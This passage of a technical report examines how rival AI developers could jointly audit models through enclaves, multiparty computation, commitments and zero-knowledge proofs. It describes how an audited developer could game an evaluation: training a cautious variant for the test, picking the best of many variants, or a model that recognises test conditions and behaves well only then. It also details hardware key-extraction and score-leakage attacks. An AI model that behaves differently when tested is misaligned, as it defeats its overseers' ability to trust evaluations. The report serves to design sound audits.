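Size is a harder limit. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte at one byte per weight, so it needs at least 13 processors like the H100, and the enclave has to protect all of them and the connections between them. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such enclaves could not yet span several graphics processors. Trask and colleagues name clusters of many machines as their next step. The pilot showed that the method works for a small commercial model, but nobody has yet reported a double-blind test of a developer's largest model.

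Enclaves may get more routine use in medicine. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service that tests medical AI models on patient data inside Google's enclaves, without exposing the data or the model's code. In the X-ray trial, much the same task took 15 minutes per image with MPC.

Audits with more than two parties need further work. According to *Cove*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, existing enclave systems use a custom protocol for each kind of audit and must re-establish trust for every new arrangement. An institute testing five developers' models would not want to repeat the pilot's legal and code reviews five times.

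### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on enclaves, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, in which the attacker attaches a small device to the computer's memory. The first two worked only on an older type of memory. TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed in October, also works on the current type. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes it as cheap and simple, and says it defeats the latest protections of all three big chip makers. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system.

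The weakness comes from how the chips encrypt memory. Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, so the same data stored in the same place always has the same encrypted form (The Hacker News, 2025). An attacker who watches the memory for long enough can match encrypted values to their contents without breaking the encryption.

The researchers used this to extract attestation keys. Someone with such a key can sign a report for a computer that has no protection at all, so the attack affects more than the machine it targets. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a thread on an Ethereum research forum, describes a forged report with nonsensical fingerprints that still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. B would catch these by comparing them with the expected fingerprints, but a forger could just as easily copy the expected ones into the report.

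The attack also undermines graphics processors. Nvidia's system relies on the main processor's enclave as its anchor of trust, and SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying they could break the graphics processor's attestation. The pilot combined an Nvidia H100 with Intel TDX, one of the technologies from which the researchers extracted keys.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position on earlier attacks, and SC Media reports that neither company plans a fix. According to the forum thread, Intel cannot repair the memory encryption with a software update, so current processors will remain vulnerable.

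This may be acceptable to many cloud customers, because they mostly worry about hackers and careless employees, who rarely get near the servers. Rival developers worry about each other. If A owns the data centre, A has the physical access and the control of the operating system that the attack requires. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover readable data even by physically inspecting the memory, but TEE.fail shows that this claim is too strong. Nobody has suggested that Google tampered with the machine in the pilot, but AVERI could not have ruled out tampering from the attestation alone.

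Physical security would help. A and B could buy a new server together, record its chip's public key, put it in a building that neither controls and have staff from both companies guard it until the test is over. They would accept only reports signed by that chip, so keys stolen from other machines would be useless. Guarding one server for a few hours takes far fewer resources than years of computing. If the model fills a large cluster, though, they would have to guard a whole room of equipment, and A might be unwilling to move its weights there.

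### Choosing between the two methods

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from different hardware makers, so that outsiders can rely on whichever they trust. This makes a false result less likely, but it also makes a leak more likely, because each enclave holds a copy of both secrets and breaking one enclave is enough to expose them.

A and B could instead split their secrets into shares and run an MPC protocol between an Intel enclave and an AMD enclave. An attacker would then have to break both enclaves to read the secrets, but the test would be as slow as any other MPC test. Most developers would probably find this worthwhile only for a short multiple-choice test.

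| | MPC | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | With two parties, only the cryptography and one's own machines. With a dealer or a third party, also that it doesn't collude. Most fast systems assume semi-honest parties. | The chip makers, anyone with physical access to the machine, and whoever wrote or reviewed the software. |
| Speed | About five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model in PUMA. | About 1 percent slower than normal for Llama2-7B (Rajore and colleagues). Nvidia's own figure is below 5 percent. |
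| Model size | 13 billion parameters at most with conventional protection, usually with approximations and a visible design. | A commercial Gemini model on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The design can stay hidden. |
| Evidence left behind | Each party has its own record of the messages. An outsider normally can't tell whether the two made up the result. | A signed report on the software. With a public log, also a signed link between model, test and result, which is worthless if someone has stolen the signing key. |

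## How can each side know that the other's model and data are the real ones?

An enclave's signed report identifies the software that ran, and an MPC protocol secure against malicious parties guarantees that the parties computed the agreed function correctly. Neither shows that A supplied the model it sells or that B supplied a fair test.

Even an ideal referee can only work with what the parties hand over, so it cannot guarantee that the model and data are the real ones. Lindell and Pinkas (2009) note in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* that a malicious party in a secure two-party protocol can still refuse to take part, enter a different input, or stop early.

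The security definition gives B some protection because each party has to choose its input without knowing the other's. A therefore can't adapt its model to the exact questions in the run, though it can still tailor the model to the subject of the test.

### Two frauds

Suppose the test contains 500 prompts, some dangerous and some harmless, and a model scores a point for refusing a dangerous prompt or answering a harmless one. A high score is good for A.

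Developer A could train an unusually cautious version of its model for the audit and sell a different one. Or it could make many versions and enter the one that scores highest. Trask and colleagues cite research on a frontier lab that tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. If a model handles 80 percent of audit prompts correctly, its score on a 500-prompt test typically varies by about 1.8 percentage points by chance. The top scorer among 27 equally good variants would score about 3.6 points too high, if the chance variations in their scores were independent.

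B could cheat by mislabelling prompts. If A's model deserves 400 of 500 points and B flips 50 labels at random, the model loses about 40 points and gains about 10, so its score falls from 80 to 74 percent. B could also label every prompt correctly but choose the prompts unfairly, by sending 5,000 prompts to A's public service and building the whole test from the 1,000 or so that the model gets wrong. A might notice the prompts in its logs, but it could not prove afterwards that B had used them.

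### Committing to the model before the test

The usual defence against a last-minute swap is a commitment:

1. A fixes the weights and everything else that affects the answers, such as hidden instructions, filters and settings. It adds a random number, computes a hash of the whole package and publishes it.
2. B does the same for its prompts and labels. The random number matters here because A could otherwise guess a short item and check the guess against the hash.
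3. Both enter their inputs as secret shares, and the protocol checks the shares against the commitments.
4. The test runs only if both checks succeed.

Step 3 is the hard part, because A could state its hash and still enter other weights. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) solves this with a trusted loader that hashes the same bytes it secret-shares, but the trusted hardware then has access to every input. In ordinary MPC, no machine has access to all the weights, so the parties must check the hash on secret shares. Computing a standard hash this way is very slow because hash functions consist of many nonlinear operations.

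Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, found a much cheaper check for their audit system, Arc. It treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial. A toy model with the weights 5, 11 and 2 becomes

g(z) = 5z + 11z² + 2z³

and the check, again counting modulo 97, works as follows:

1. Before the audit, A publishes a polynomial commitment to g. This is a short value that fixes g and later lets A prove what g equals at any given point, without revealing the weights.
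2. In the audit, A enters its weights as shares. It also enters a random mask, say 60, and commits to it.
3. The parties jointly draw a random point, say z = 10.
4. They compute g(10) + 60 on the shares and open the result: 50 + 1,100 + 2,000 + 60 = 3,210, which is 9 modulo 97.
5. A proves that the committed polynomial plus the committed mask also equals 9 at that point.

If A had entered 12 instead of 11, step 4 would give 12, and A would have to prove something false. Two different polynomials of this size agree at no more than three of the 97 points, so A would escape detection at most about 3 percent of the time. The real modulus has more than 70 digits, which makes the chance negligible even for billions of weights. The check takes little work because everyone knows the random point, so each party can multiply its shares by powers of that point without sending messages. The mask hides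 what g(10) would otherwise reveal about the weights.

Lycklama and colleagues compared this check with two earlier methods. One computes a standard hash, SHA-3, on the shares, and the other uses Pedersen commitments to commit to every number separately. The table shows how much time each method added to one round of training on secret shares, with three semi-honest computing parties on a local network. The team extrapolated some of the longest times.

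| Model | Training alone | Added by Arc | Added by SHA-3 | Added by Pedersen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3,000 parameters | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds | 570 seconds |
| Image classifier, 431,000 parameters | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
| Image classifier, 3.9 million parameters | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| Transformer, 85 million parameters | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

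When the parties only run a model, the check takes much longer than answering a single question, but only a few minutes for the transformer. An audit needs to check the model just once for all its questions. The work grows in proportion to the number of weights, so checking a 7-billion-parameter model might take several hours, which is short compared with the time MPC needs for the test itself.

Arc also links training, use and audit. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on a loan application and refuses it. The customer receives a 720-byte receipt containing signed commitments to the training data, the model, the application and the decision. If the customer later requests an audit, the bank and the data owners have to enter their inputs again, and Arc checks them against the receipt. If an input doesn't match, Arc identifies the party at fault.

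### Proving the result instead of computing it together

A could also run the test alone and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced the result. Anyone can check such a proof later. *NanoZK* (2026) points out that MPC offers outsiders no comparable evidence of which model ran.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, an early system of this kind. The developer commits to its training data, proves that it carried out each training step correctly, and commits to the final weights. Users can then request an audit, and the developer returns the answer with a proof. The system handled small image classifiers and a simple film recommender. For the main classifier, proving one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking the proof took about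 10 milliseconds.

ZKAudit's cost depended on the audit. Checking the recommender for a suspiciously low ranking of a film cost $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points and $10.59 for one within 1 point. Comparing 1,020 training images with a copyright holder's work cost $108. An audit that retrained the recommender with altered inputs cost $8,456. ZKAudit reveals the model's design, and it doesn't protect against manipulated training data, because a developer can commit to that data too.

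Later work handled much larger models by leaving training out of the proof. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove only how well a committed model does on an auditor's text. Their largest model has 13 billion parameters, compared with about 3.5 million in ZKAudit. They estimate that proving the result for one 512-token text takes 131 seconds on a single graphics processor, and checking it takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, but only once per model. At that rate, committing to a 70-billion-parameter model would take less than three hours.

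These times are sums of separate benchmarks on artificial numbers, not measurements of a complete audit. The proof applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, and this copy may behave slightly differently from the product.

For rivals, the bigger drawback is that A must see B's questions to construct the proof. Liang and colleagues require A to commit to its model before the auditor chooses the questions, so A can't adapt that model to them, but it can train its next model on them. Zero-knowledge audits therefore suit a test owner who can keep writing new questions, while an institute with 500 expert-written questions would probably prefer MPC.

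### Tying the commitment to the public service

Even after A proves that it entered the committed model, B still needs to know that A serves customers the same one. The enclave prototype described earlier shows this with a signed record for every answer. Zero-knowledge proofs can show it without special hardware, but *NanoZK*, which works at the scale of GPT-2, is meant for uses where waiting minutes for a proof is acceptable.

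B could use such proofs for spot checks. It would buy ordinary access to A's service, collect answers with commitments attached, and only then choose which answers A must prove. If A used a different model for 10 percent of requests, 30 random checks would expose it about 96 percent of the time.

Other methods compare answers without inspecting the model itself. *CertClaim* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which an auditor sends the same prompts to the claimed model and to the service, and rejects the claim if the answers differ more than chance would explain. This assumes that the service's configuration stays fixed, so a legitimate change of settings could look like fraud. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. B has no such copy, but the audit could instead release the committed model's answers to a few harmless prompts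 for B to use as a reference.

Developers also update their models openly. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that audit evidence expires whenever the provider changes the model. It advises organisations to use a fixed version where possible, record which model answered each request, and treat a retirement notice or a changed fingerprint as a reason for a new audit. A and B could write the same rule into their agreement, so that a score applies to only one commitment and expires when A replaces the model.

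### Checking the test

A commitment stops B from changing its test later, but it doesn't make the test fair. An independent institute could review the prompts and labels and sign B's commitment, and the protocol would then accept only the test it signed. The Gemini pilot separated some of these roles. Trask and colleagues report that MLCommons working groups set the hazard categories and the criteria for violations, while outside suppliers wrote the prompts under strict rules on secrecy and origin.

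A reviewer can check a random sample instead of reading everything. If B has flipped 50 of the 500 labels, a random sample of 30 items will include at least one of them about 96 percent of the time. If B has flipped only five, the same sample will miss them all about 73 percent of the time, but five labels can change the score by at most one percentage point. The parties have to draw the sample jointly after B has committed to the data, because B would otherwise know which items to label correctly. A could inspect the sample if B is willing to retire those prompts.

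If B chooses prompts because A's model fails on them, sampling won't catch this, since the prompts' labels are correct. Drawing 500 prompts at random from a larger pool helps only if someone other than B assembled the pool.

### Exchanging roles

A and B can also swap roles and run both models on both tests. Wrong labels in B's test would then lower B's own score too, unless B had trained its model to match them. Prompts targeted at A's model would produce a large gap, for example if A's model scored 82 percent on A's test and 55 percent on B's, while B's model scored about 80 percent on both. Such a gap would be grounds for suspicion but wouldn't prove targeting, because developers naturally train their models for the risks they test.

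A developer's score on its own test is weak evidence, since the developer may have trained its model on the questions. Exchanging roles, so that each developer also tests the other's model, mainly discourages cheating because each side can retaliate. It also gives both sides a reason to set easy tests and publish flattering scores. A third test, from an institute that sells no models, would make such collusion harder.

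### When one side sees the score first

If B sends its share of the total first, A can see the score and quit. B will notice, but A can blame a network fault and ask to start again. If A can abandon every failed run and try again with new questions, a poor model with a 20 percent chance of passing any one test has a 67 percent chance of passing within five attempts.

Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no general method can guarantee that either both parties get the result or neither does, if either may cheat. *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that some functions, including the millionaires' problem, are exceptions. But its protocols suit functions with few possible inputs, and a language model has far too many possible weights.

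A weaker guarantee is possible when there are few possible results. *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon and Katz, 2008) covers any function with a reasonably small range of inputs or outputs, such as a score from 0 to 500. The parties receive a candidate result in each round, and these results are real only from a secretly chosen round onwards. A party that quits early usually can't tell whether it has seen the real score. This method requires extra rounds and leaves a small chance that a party will gain an advantage by quitting.

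Another approach is to release the result a little at a time, so that neither side gets far ahead. But the party with more computing power may be able to work out the rest sooner. *Efficient and Secure Multi-Party Computation with Faulty Majority and Complete Fairness* (2004) deals with this by letting the protocol depend on how long the adversary can compute.

Adding a third party to the computation makes the problem easier, because if at most one of the three cheats, the other two can finish the calculation. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025) gives a semi-trusted third party enough information that, if A refuses to reveal its share, B and the third party can recover it together. The paper applies this method to linear models, which are much simpler than language models. Some other schemes call in an arbitrator only after a dispute,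 but *Efficiently Making Secure Two-Party Computation Fair* (2017) notes that the arbitrator may have to redo almost the whole computation, which would be impractical for an audit that had already taken months.

A and B could also discourage quitting by publicly registering the audit and both commitments before it starts, and agreeing that whoever stops it forfeits a deposit. The register would also show how many variants A had entered. But outsiders would need to know who stopped, because if every unfinished run counted against A, B could stop the audit whenever A's model was about to do well.

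Some protocols offer identifiable abort, which exposes at least one cheater when a run fails. *SoK* (2025) describes it as a countermeasure against parties that keep forcing the computation to stop. Because identifying the cheater is slow, Arc uses a faster protocol first and repeats the computation with identifiable abort only if the first run fails. The commitments guarantee that both runs use the same inputs. Two companies could still accuse each other of going silent, so they would probably need a neutral server to relay and timestamp their messages.

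In a zero-knowledge audit, A always learns the score first because it runs the model itself. To address this, B sends its questions through a public register, and A fails the audit if it doesn't deliver a valid proof by the deadline. B can't sabotage the computation because it takes no part in it.

### Real inputs and misleading scores

Even with the right model, an honest test and a completed run, the score may not measure what the parties think it does. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) reports that rankings can shift when evaluators change the reference answers, the pass threshold or the format, even though the models' predictions stay the same. A and B should therefore commit to the scoring rules along with the test. This stops either of them from picking favourable rules afterwards, but it doesn't show whether a model that refuses 500 written prompts would also refuse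 a patient attacker.

The model could also recognise test conditions and behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen's engines did in emissions tests. A commitment wouldn't reveal this, because the weights would be the same during the test and afterwards. What customers see also depends on more than the weights. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) notes that the same model can behave differently across regions, product tiers and dates if the provider changes the policies around it. If A commits only to the weights, it can remove a safety filter the day after the audit without breaking the commitment.

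## What can the final output reveal about the private inputs?

The logistic regression protocol hides every intermediate number, but Fienberg and colleagues warn that it does not prevent leakage through the final output. *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) calls this "acceptable leakage" and notes that it also occurs when the parties use a trusted third party or secure hardware. Switching from MPC to an enclave therefore doesn't prevent it.

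Some newer protocols state what they leak. *BlindStep* (2026), a protocol for joint reasoning over private data, lists four kinds of leakage: the public settings, the shape of the computation, a bit that shows whether the data overflowed the agreed limits, and the outputs that a public policy allows. From such a list, A and B can tell which numbers they will see, but they still have to work out what those numbers imply.

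### Four secret labels

Suppose A holds one feature for each of four records, x = 1, 2, 4, 8, and B holds the matching labels, y = 1, 0, 1, 0. The feature might be the number of times an attacker rephrased a request, and the label might record whether the model finally complied. When A and B fit a logistic regression with the secure protocol, each learns only the number of rounds, an intercept of about 1.49 and a slope of about −0.415.

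A can put its own x values into the fitted model:

| x | Fitted probability | x times probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| 2 | 0.659 | 1.319 |
| 4 | 0.458 | 1.830 |
| 8 | 0.138 | 1.106 |
| Total | 2.00 | 5.00 |

At the best fit the gradient is zero, which means that

Σ xᵢyᵢ = Σ xᵢσ(xᵢ·β) = 5

The left side is the sum of the x values whose label is 1. Among 1, 2, 4 and 8, only 1 + 4 makes 5, so A knows that the labels are 1, 0, 1, 0. A learned them from the output of the agreed function. The messages leaked nothing, and A would have learned the same from an ideal referee.

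The example is an extreme case because every selection from 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different sum. If the features were 1, 2, 3 and 4, a total of 5 could come from 1 + 4 or from 2 + 3. Both sets of labels produce an intercept and slope of zero, so A could not tell them apart. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) gives a similar example for ordinary linear regression. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the line f(x) = x, and so do (1, 1) and (2, 2), so nobody can recover the points from the line.

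With more records, more sets of labels usually produce the same output. With 20 records and whole-number features from 1 to 10, there are over a million possible sets of binary labels. The intercept and slope together reveal how many labels are 1 and the sum of the feature values for those records. These two numbers can take at most 4,221 combinations, so on average about 250 sets of labels fit each combination.

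If A had 30 records with features measured to a dozen digits, almost every one of the billion possible label sets would have a unique sum. A computer can search a billion sums quickly, so A could find the labels if the protocol released the coefficients with similar precision.

Extra features also help A, because each coefficient adds an equation. When there are far more features than records, as in the breast cancer data that De Cock and colleagues used, a regression can usually fit every patient's outcome exactly. A party that held the gene measurements could then run the finished model on each patient's measurements to learn the outcome.

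Repeating a regression has the same effect as adding features. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith, 2012) studies an attacker who knows all the features and sees regressions of the same secret labels on many different groups of them. Because each label is 0 or 1, every regression gives the attacker linear equations in the labels, which a computer can solve efficiently. When the number of features grows in proportion to the number of records, the attacker recovers nearly all the labels. Random errors in the coefficients don't prevent this if they are well below 1/√n, which is 0.01 for n = 10,000 records. If A and B reran their regression every month with a few new features on the same records, they would give each other such equations.

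### One unknown record

Developers who pool their records would usually hold different records with the same features. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) proved in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* that an attacker who knows every record except one can recover the missing record exactly from the coefficients of a logistic regression.

For example, suppose B knows the first three of the four records above, with their labels, but not the fourth. For each known record, B calculates the error by subtracting the fitted probability from the label. The three errors add up to 0.138, and the three products of x and error add up to 1.106. Over all four records both totals must be zero, so the missing record has an error of −0.138, and its x times its error is −1.106. Dividing the second number by the first gives an x of about 8. The error is negative, so the label is 0.

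The method works for any number of features, whether or not the model overfits its data. Averages have the same weakness. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) describes an attack on a classifier that publishes one average-like "prototype" per class. The missing record changes only the prototype of its own class, so the attacker learns the record's class and contents.

Balle and colleagues call their attacker unrealistic, and a developer would normally contribute many records. When it does, B can calculate only A's share of the gradient at the final β. With 20 features, that share is 20 numbers, compared with 1,380 in the earlier example of ordinary fitting. Hiding the intermediate values therefore removes most of the leak, but if A contributed only one record, B can still recover it from those 20 numbers.

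More complex models can also reveal their training data. Balle and colleagues trained thousands of small image classifiers that differed in one training image, then trained another network to reconstruct that image from a classifier's weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the reconstructions had an average error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0291 for the most similar image the attacker already had. The attack still worked when the attacker saw only the classifier's raw scores, but it failed when the attacker didn't know the random weights from which training started. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method from 2024 that needs no knowledge of the other records. It can recover a whole training set exactly or almost exactly from a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) and the record counts published with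 it.

### What one score gives away

An audit of a finished model would normally release a score but no coefficients. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, warn that someone could reverse-engineer even summarised results to learn about the data or the model.

A single score can't reveal much. The number of correct answers to 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most log₂(1,001), or about 10 bits. If B already knew that A's model gets 80 percent of such questions right, the exact count would add less than 6 bits. The exceptions are scores of zero and 1,000, which reveal the result on every question.

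Comparing two scores can reveal more than either score alone. If A's model gets 812 of 1,000 questions right, and 813 right when B adds one more question, then the model answered the new question correctly. B could learn the result on every question by leaving out a different one in each run. Statisticians call this differencing. It can also happen by accident, for example if the parties publish one score for all the questions and another that excludes those on a single sensitive topic.

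Differencing is easiest when only two parties compute a total, since each can subtract its own number to get the other's. Suppose several developers add up their serious incidents from last year. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) shows that a participant learns the same amount whatever number it enters, because it can always subtract that number from the total, so a target's number is hidden only by those of the remaining participants.

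*On the generic structures of the protocols for quantum auction* (2026) calculates how much a sum reveals about one of the numbers in it when each is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. A participant first subtracts its own number from the total, so with six developers it is left with the sum of the other five numbers.

| Developers taking part | Bits each learns about one rival's number (out of 6.64) |
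|---|---|
| 2 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 0.721 |
| 4 | 0.316 |
| 6 | 0.163 |
| 11 | 0.076 |

Adding a third developer removes most of the leak, but collusion can restore it. If three of five developers share their numbers with each other, they can work out the sum of the other two and learn 0.721 bits about each. If four collude, they learn the fifth number exactly.

Baccarini and colleagues also modelled salary averages like those in the Boston study. An attacker's uncertainty about a participant's input falls by less than 5 percent when at least five others take part besides the participant and the attacker. Limiting the drop to 1 percent takes 24 others. If the group repeats the calculation with half the participants replaced, and a participant enters the same number again, the second drop is about 30 percent as large as the first. These figures are reassuring for a study of a city's many employers,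 but less so for an audit of frontier models, because only a handful of companies build them.

### Reconstruction from many totals

Combining totals can reveal individual results, even when each total is harmless on its own. Suppose an audit reports that A's model got one of questions 1 and 2 right, one of questions 2 and 3, and both of questions 1 and 3. Although the report contains no individual results, a reader can work out that the model answered questions 1 and 3 correctly and question 2 incorrectly.

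Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that an attacker can reconstruct private data from many totals, even inaccurate ones. As Kasiviswanathan and colleagues summarise the result, an attacker can recover nearly all of *n* secret bits from roughly n log n totals over random selections, provided the errors are well below √n. For 1,000 questions with one secret bit each, that is about 7,000 totals with errors well below 32. Later researchers reduced the number of totals to a constant multiple of *n* and found methods that work even if a small fraction of the totals are completely wrong.

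A detailed audit report could come close to revealing a model's individual answers. If developer B sorts 1,000 questions by ten subjects, five languages, four levels of difficulty and five formats, there are 1,000 possible combinations. A table with a score for each would have one question per entry on average. B knows which questions belong to each entry, so it could work out how the model did on many of the individual questions.

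### Recovering an answer key from a leaderboard

Scores can also leak the test's answers to the model owner. Machine-learning competitions have long had this problem, because they publish the test questions, keep the answers secret and report a score for each submission. Model owner A would be in the same position as a contestant if B let it see the questions but not the answers.

A could submit a list of yes-or-no answers, change one answer, submit the list again and see whether the score rises. This takes one submission per question, plus one. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that gains a little information about every answer at once:

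1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that get more than half the answers right.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the remaining lists give.

On a test of 4,000 questions, a list of random answers gets about 2,000 right, give or take 32. Lists that score above average get about 25 more right than that. A majority vote among 250 of these above-average lists would get about 58 percent of the answers right without any knowledge of the subject.

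Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. The final answers scored far above chance on those 4,000 because the attack had picked up leaked labels, but they did no better than guessing on the other 8,000.

Their proposed defence, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it clearly beats the contestant's previous best. Other researchers soon found ways around it. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack in which a contestant builds up a prediction step by step and records which feature caused each jump in the score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that a contestant could open a new account for every submission, so there is never a previous best to beat. A developer could do much the same by entering variants of one model as separate products.

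More detailed scores make the attack easier. Many competitions use log-loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where *p* is the probability that the contestant gave to the correct label. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, gives an example with two images and three possible labels. The contestant chooses odd-looking probabilities, so that each label adds a different amount to the total:

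| Correct label | Image 1 adds | Image 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 8 |
| Second | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.02 |

All nine possible totals are different. If the competition reports an average of 3, the total is 6, which can only be 2 + 4. The first image therefore has the first label, and the second image has the second label.

Whitehill tried this in a real competition on the contest website Kaggle. Entrants sorted 512 cervical scans into three categories and could submit up to five times a day. Most of Whitehill's submissions recovered six labels each, using probabilities that gave a different score for each of the 729 possible combinations. After 98 rounds, Whitehill had all 512 labels, a perfect score and fourth place among 848 entrants, without training a model on the scans. When the organisers scored the final stage on a larger test set, Whitehill fell to 225th.

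Another common score, the AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In *FHAUC*, Baykara, Ünal and Akgün (2024) developed a system that lets many organisations compute the AUC on their combined test data under encryption and reveals only the final result. They also found that an earlier method, which relied on added noise, let the coordinating server infer each organisation's own score.

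Even the final AUC can reveal labels. Whitehill's *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) shows that a contestant with accurate predictions can sometimes infer a few labels with certainty. For example, suppose a model ranks five cases and the AUC is 5/6. There must be six positive-negative pairs, with exactly one in the wrong order. From top to bottom, the labels can only be 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. Either way, the top case is positive and the bottom case is negative.

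### Models and scoring rules designed to leak

In a full MPC audit, A doesn't see the questions, which makes the leaderboard attacks much harder. However, A chooses the model, and could enter one built to fail on questions about a particular topic. Comparing its score with the normal model's would reveal roughly how many questions B asks about that topic. If the model reports probabilities, A could learn more by training it to give unusual confidence values for different kinds of questions, much as Whitehill did for individual images.

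B could abuse the scoring rule to learn which questions A's model answered dangerously. Suppose B proposes weighting dangerous answers by severity, which sounds reasonable, and gives four questions the weights 1, 2, 4 and 8. As in the four-label example, the total then reveals the individual results: a score of 5 means that only the first and third answers were dangerous. A single 64-bit score can reveal this for more than 50 questions.

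Developers can tell which secrets are at risk by comparing the size of the output with the size of each secret. For example, a whole-number score from 0 to 500 carries at most 9 bits of information.

| Secret | Approximate size | Fewest scores needed to carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gets one particular question right | 1 bit | 1 |
| Answer key for 500 four-option questions | 1,000 bits | 112 |
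| Weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each | 112 billion bits | Over 12 billion |

Whole-number scores therefore can't realistically leak a model's weights. An answer key is small enough to leak over a long series of audits, if A can tell the questions apart. A single fact about the model can leak in even one audit. For instance, B could fill its test with passages from its own unpublished documents and ask the model to complete them. A high score would suggest that A had trained on those documents.

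### Probabilities and full responses

Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It works because models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. Baccarini and colleagues trace the idea to early work by Reza Shokri and others, who needed only a model's outputs on records they chose. Later researchers found that stronger versions of the attack defeated several leading defences.

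Tlaie and Farrell include membership inference among the tests that outside evaluators should run, because it shows whether a model leaks personal data. But a competing evaluator could use the model probabilities from this test to help find out which datasets A bought or copied. A and B could agree on a function that runs the test on secret shares and releases only the overall result.

Probabilities can also reveal the model itself. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) explains how to copy a logistic regression by asking it about two inputs that differ in only one feature:

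wⱼ = [ logit(x) − logit(x′) ] / (xⱼ − x′ⱼ), where logit(x) = ln( p(x) / (1 − p(x)) )

In the four-label example, the fitted probabilities are 0.7455 at x = 1 and 0.6593 at x = 2. Their logits are 1.075 and 0.660, so the slope is 0.660 − 1.075 = −0.415. Copying a model with 20 features and an intercept takes only 21 such queries. Rounding the probabilities makes the copy less accurate. With whole percentages, 75 and 66, the calculated slope is −0.435.

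A large language model has too many layers for anyone to solve for all its weights this way, but its last step only multiplies a list of *d* internal numbers by a table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. So every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same *d* columns. If B collected slightly more than *d* complete lists, it could find *d*, the model's width, by counting how many are linearly independent. It would also learn the final table, up to an unknown change of coordinates. An audit that released complete token scores would therefore reveal part of the model's design, even if an enclave hid the rest.

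A model's written responses can include its training data. Balle and colleagues describe two early attacks by Nicholas Carlini and others. In one, the attacker typed the beginning of a training text and the model completed it, including secrets such as a credit card number. In the other, the attackers generated many samples from GPT-2 and found passages that matched its training data.

A rival could also use the responses to train a model that imitates A's. Tlaie and Farrell rank threats to remote evaluations by the skill they require, and place reverse-engineering a model through repeated questions at the lowest level, that of hobby hackers. A set of 1,000 audit answers would be small for training, but it would cover the subjects on which A most wants to keep its model's abilities private.

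### What each kind of output exposes

The table assumes an audit with 500 questions, except for the coefficients, which come from a regression on pooled records.

| Output | What it exposes about the model | What it exposes about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Whether the score is above the pass mark. Nine audits with well-chosen pass marks reveal the exact score. | Almost nothing in one audit. |
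| Rank | Which model did better. If B enters a dummy with a known score, it learns whether A's model beats that score. | Almost nothing in one audit. |
| Score | The success rate, and every result if the score is zero or perfect. Two audits that differ by one question reveal the result on that question. | At most 9 bits per audit. Many audits can reveal the answer key to a model owner who knows the questions. |
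| Coefficients | The whole fitted regression. | Totals over the records, and in bad cases every label or a complete record. |
| Responses | The model's behaviour on every question and possibly some of its training data. Complete token scores also reveal the model's width and part of its last layer. | Usually the subject of each question, to anyone who reads the answers. |

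## How can leakage through the output be limited?

MPC reveals whatever the agreed function outputs, so A and B can limit output leakage only by changing that function. The best-studied change is to add random noise to the result. Differential privacy is a framework for working out how much noise they need and what it protects.

### A limit on what one record can change

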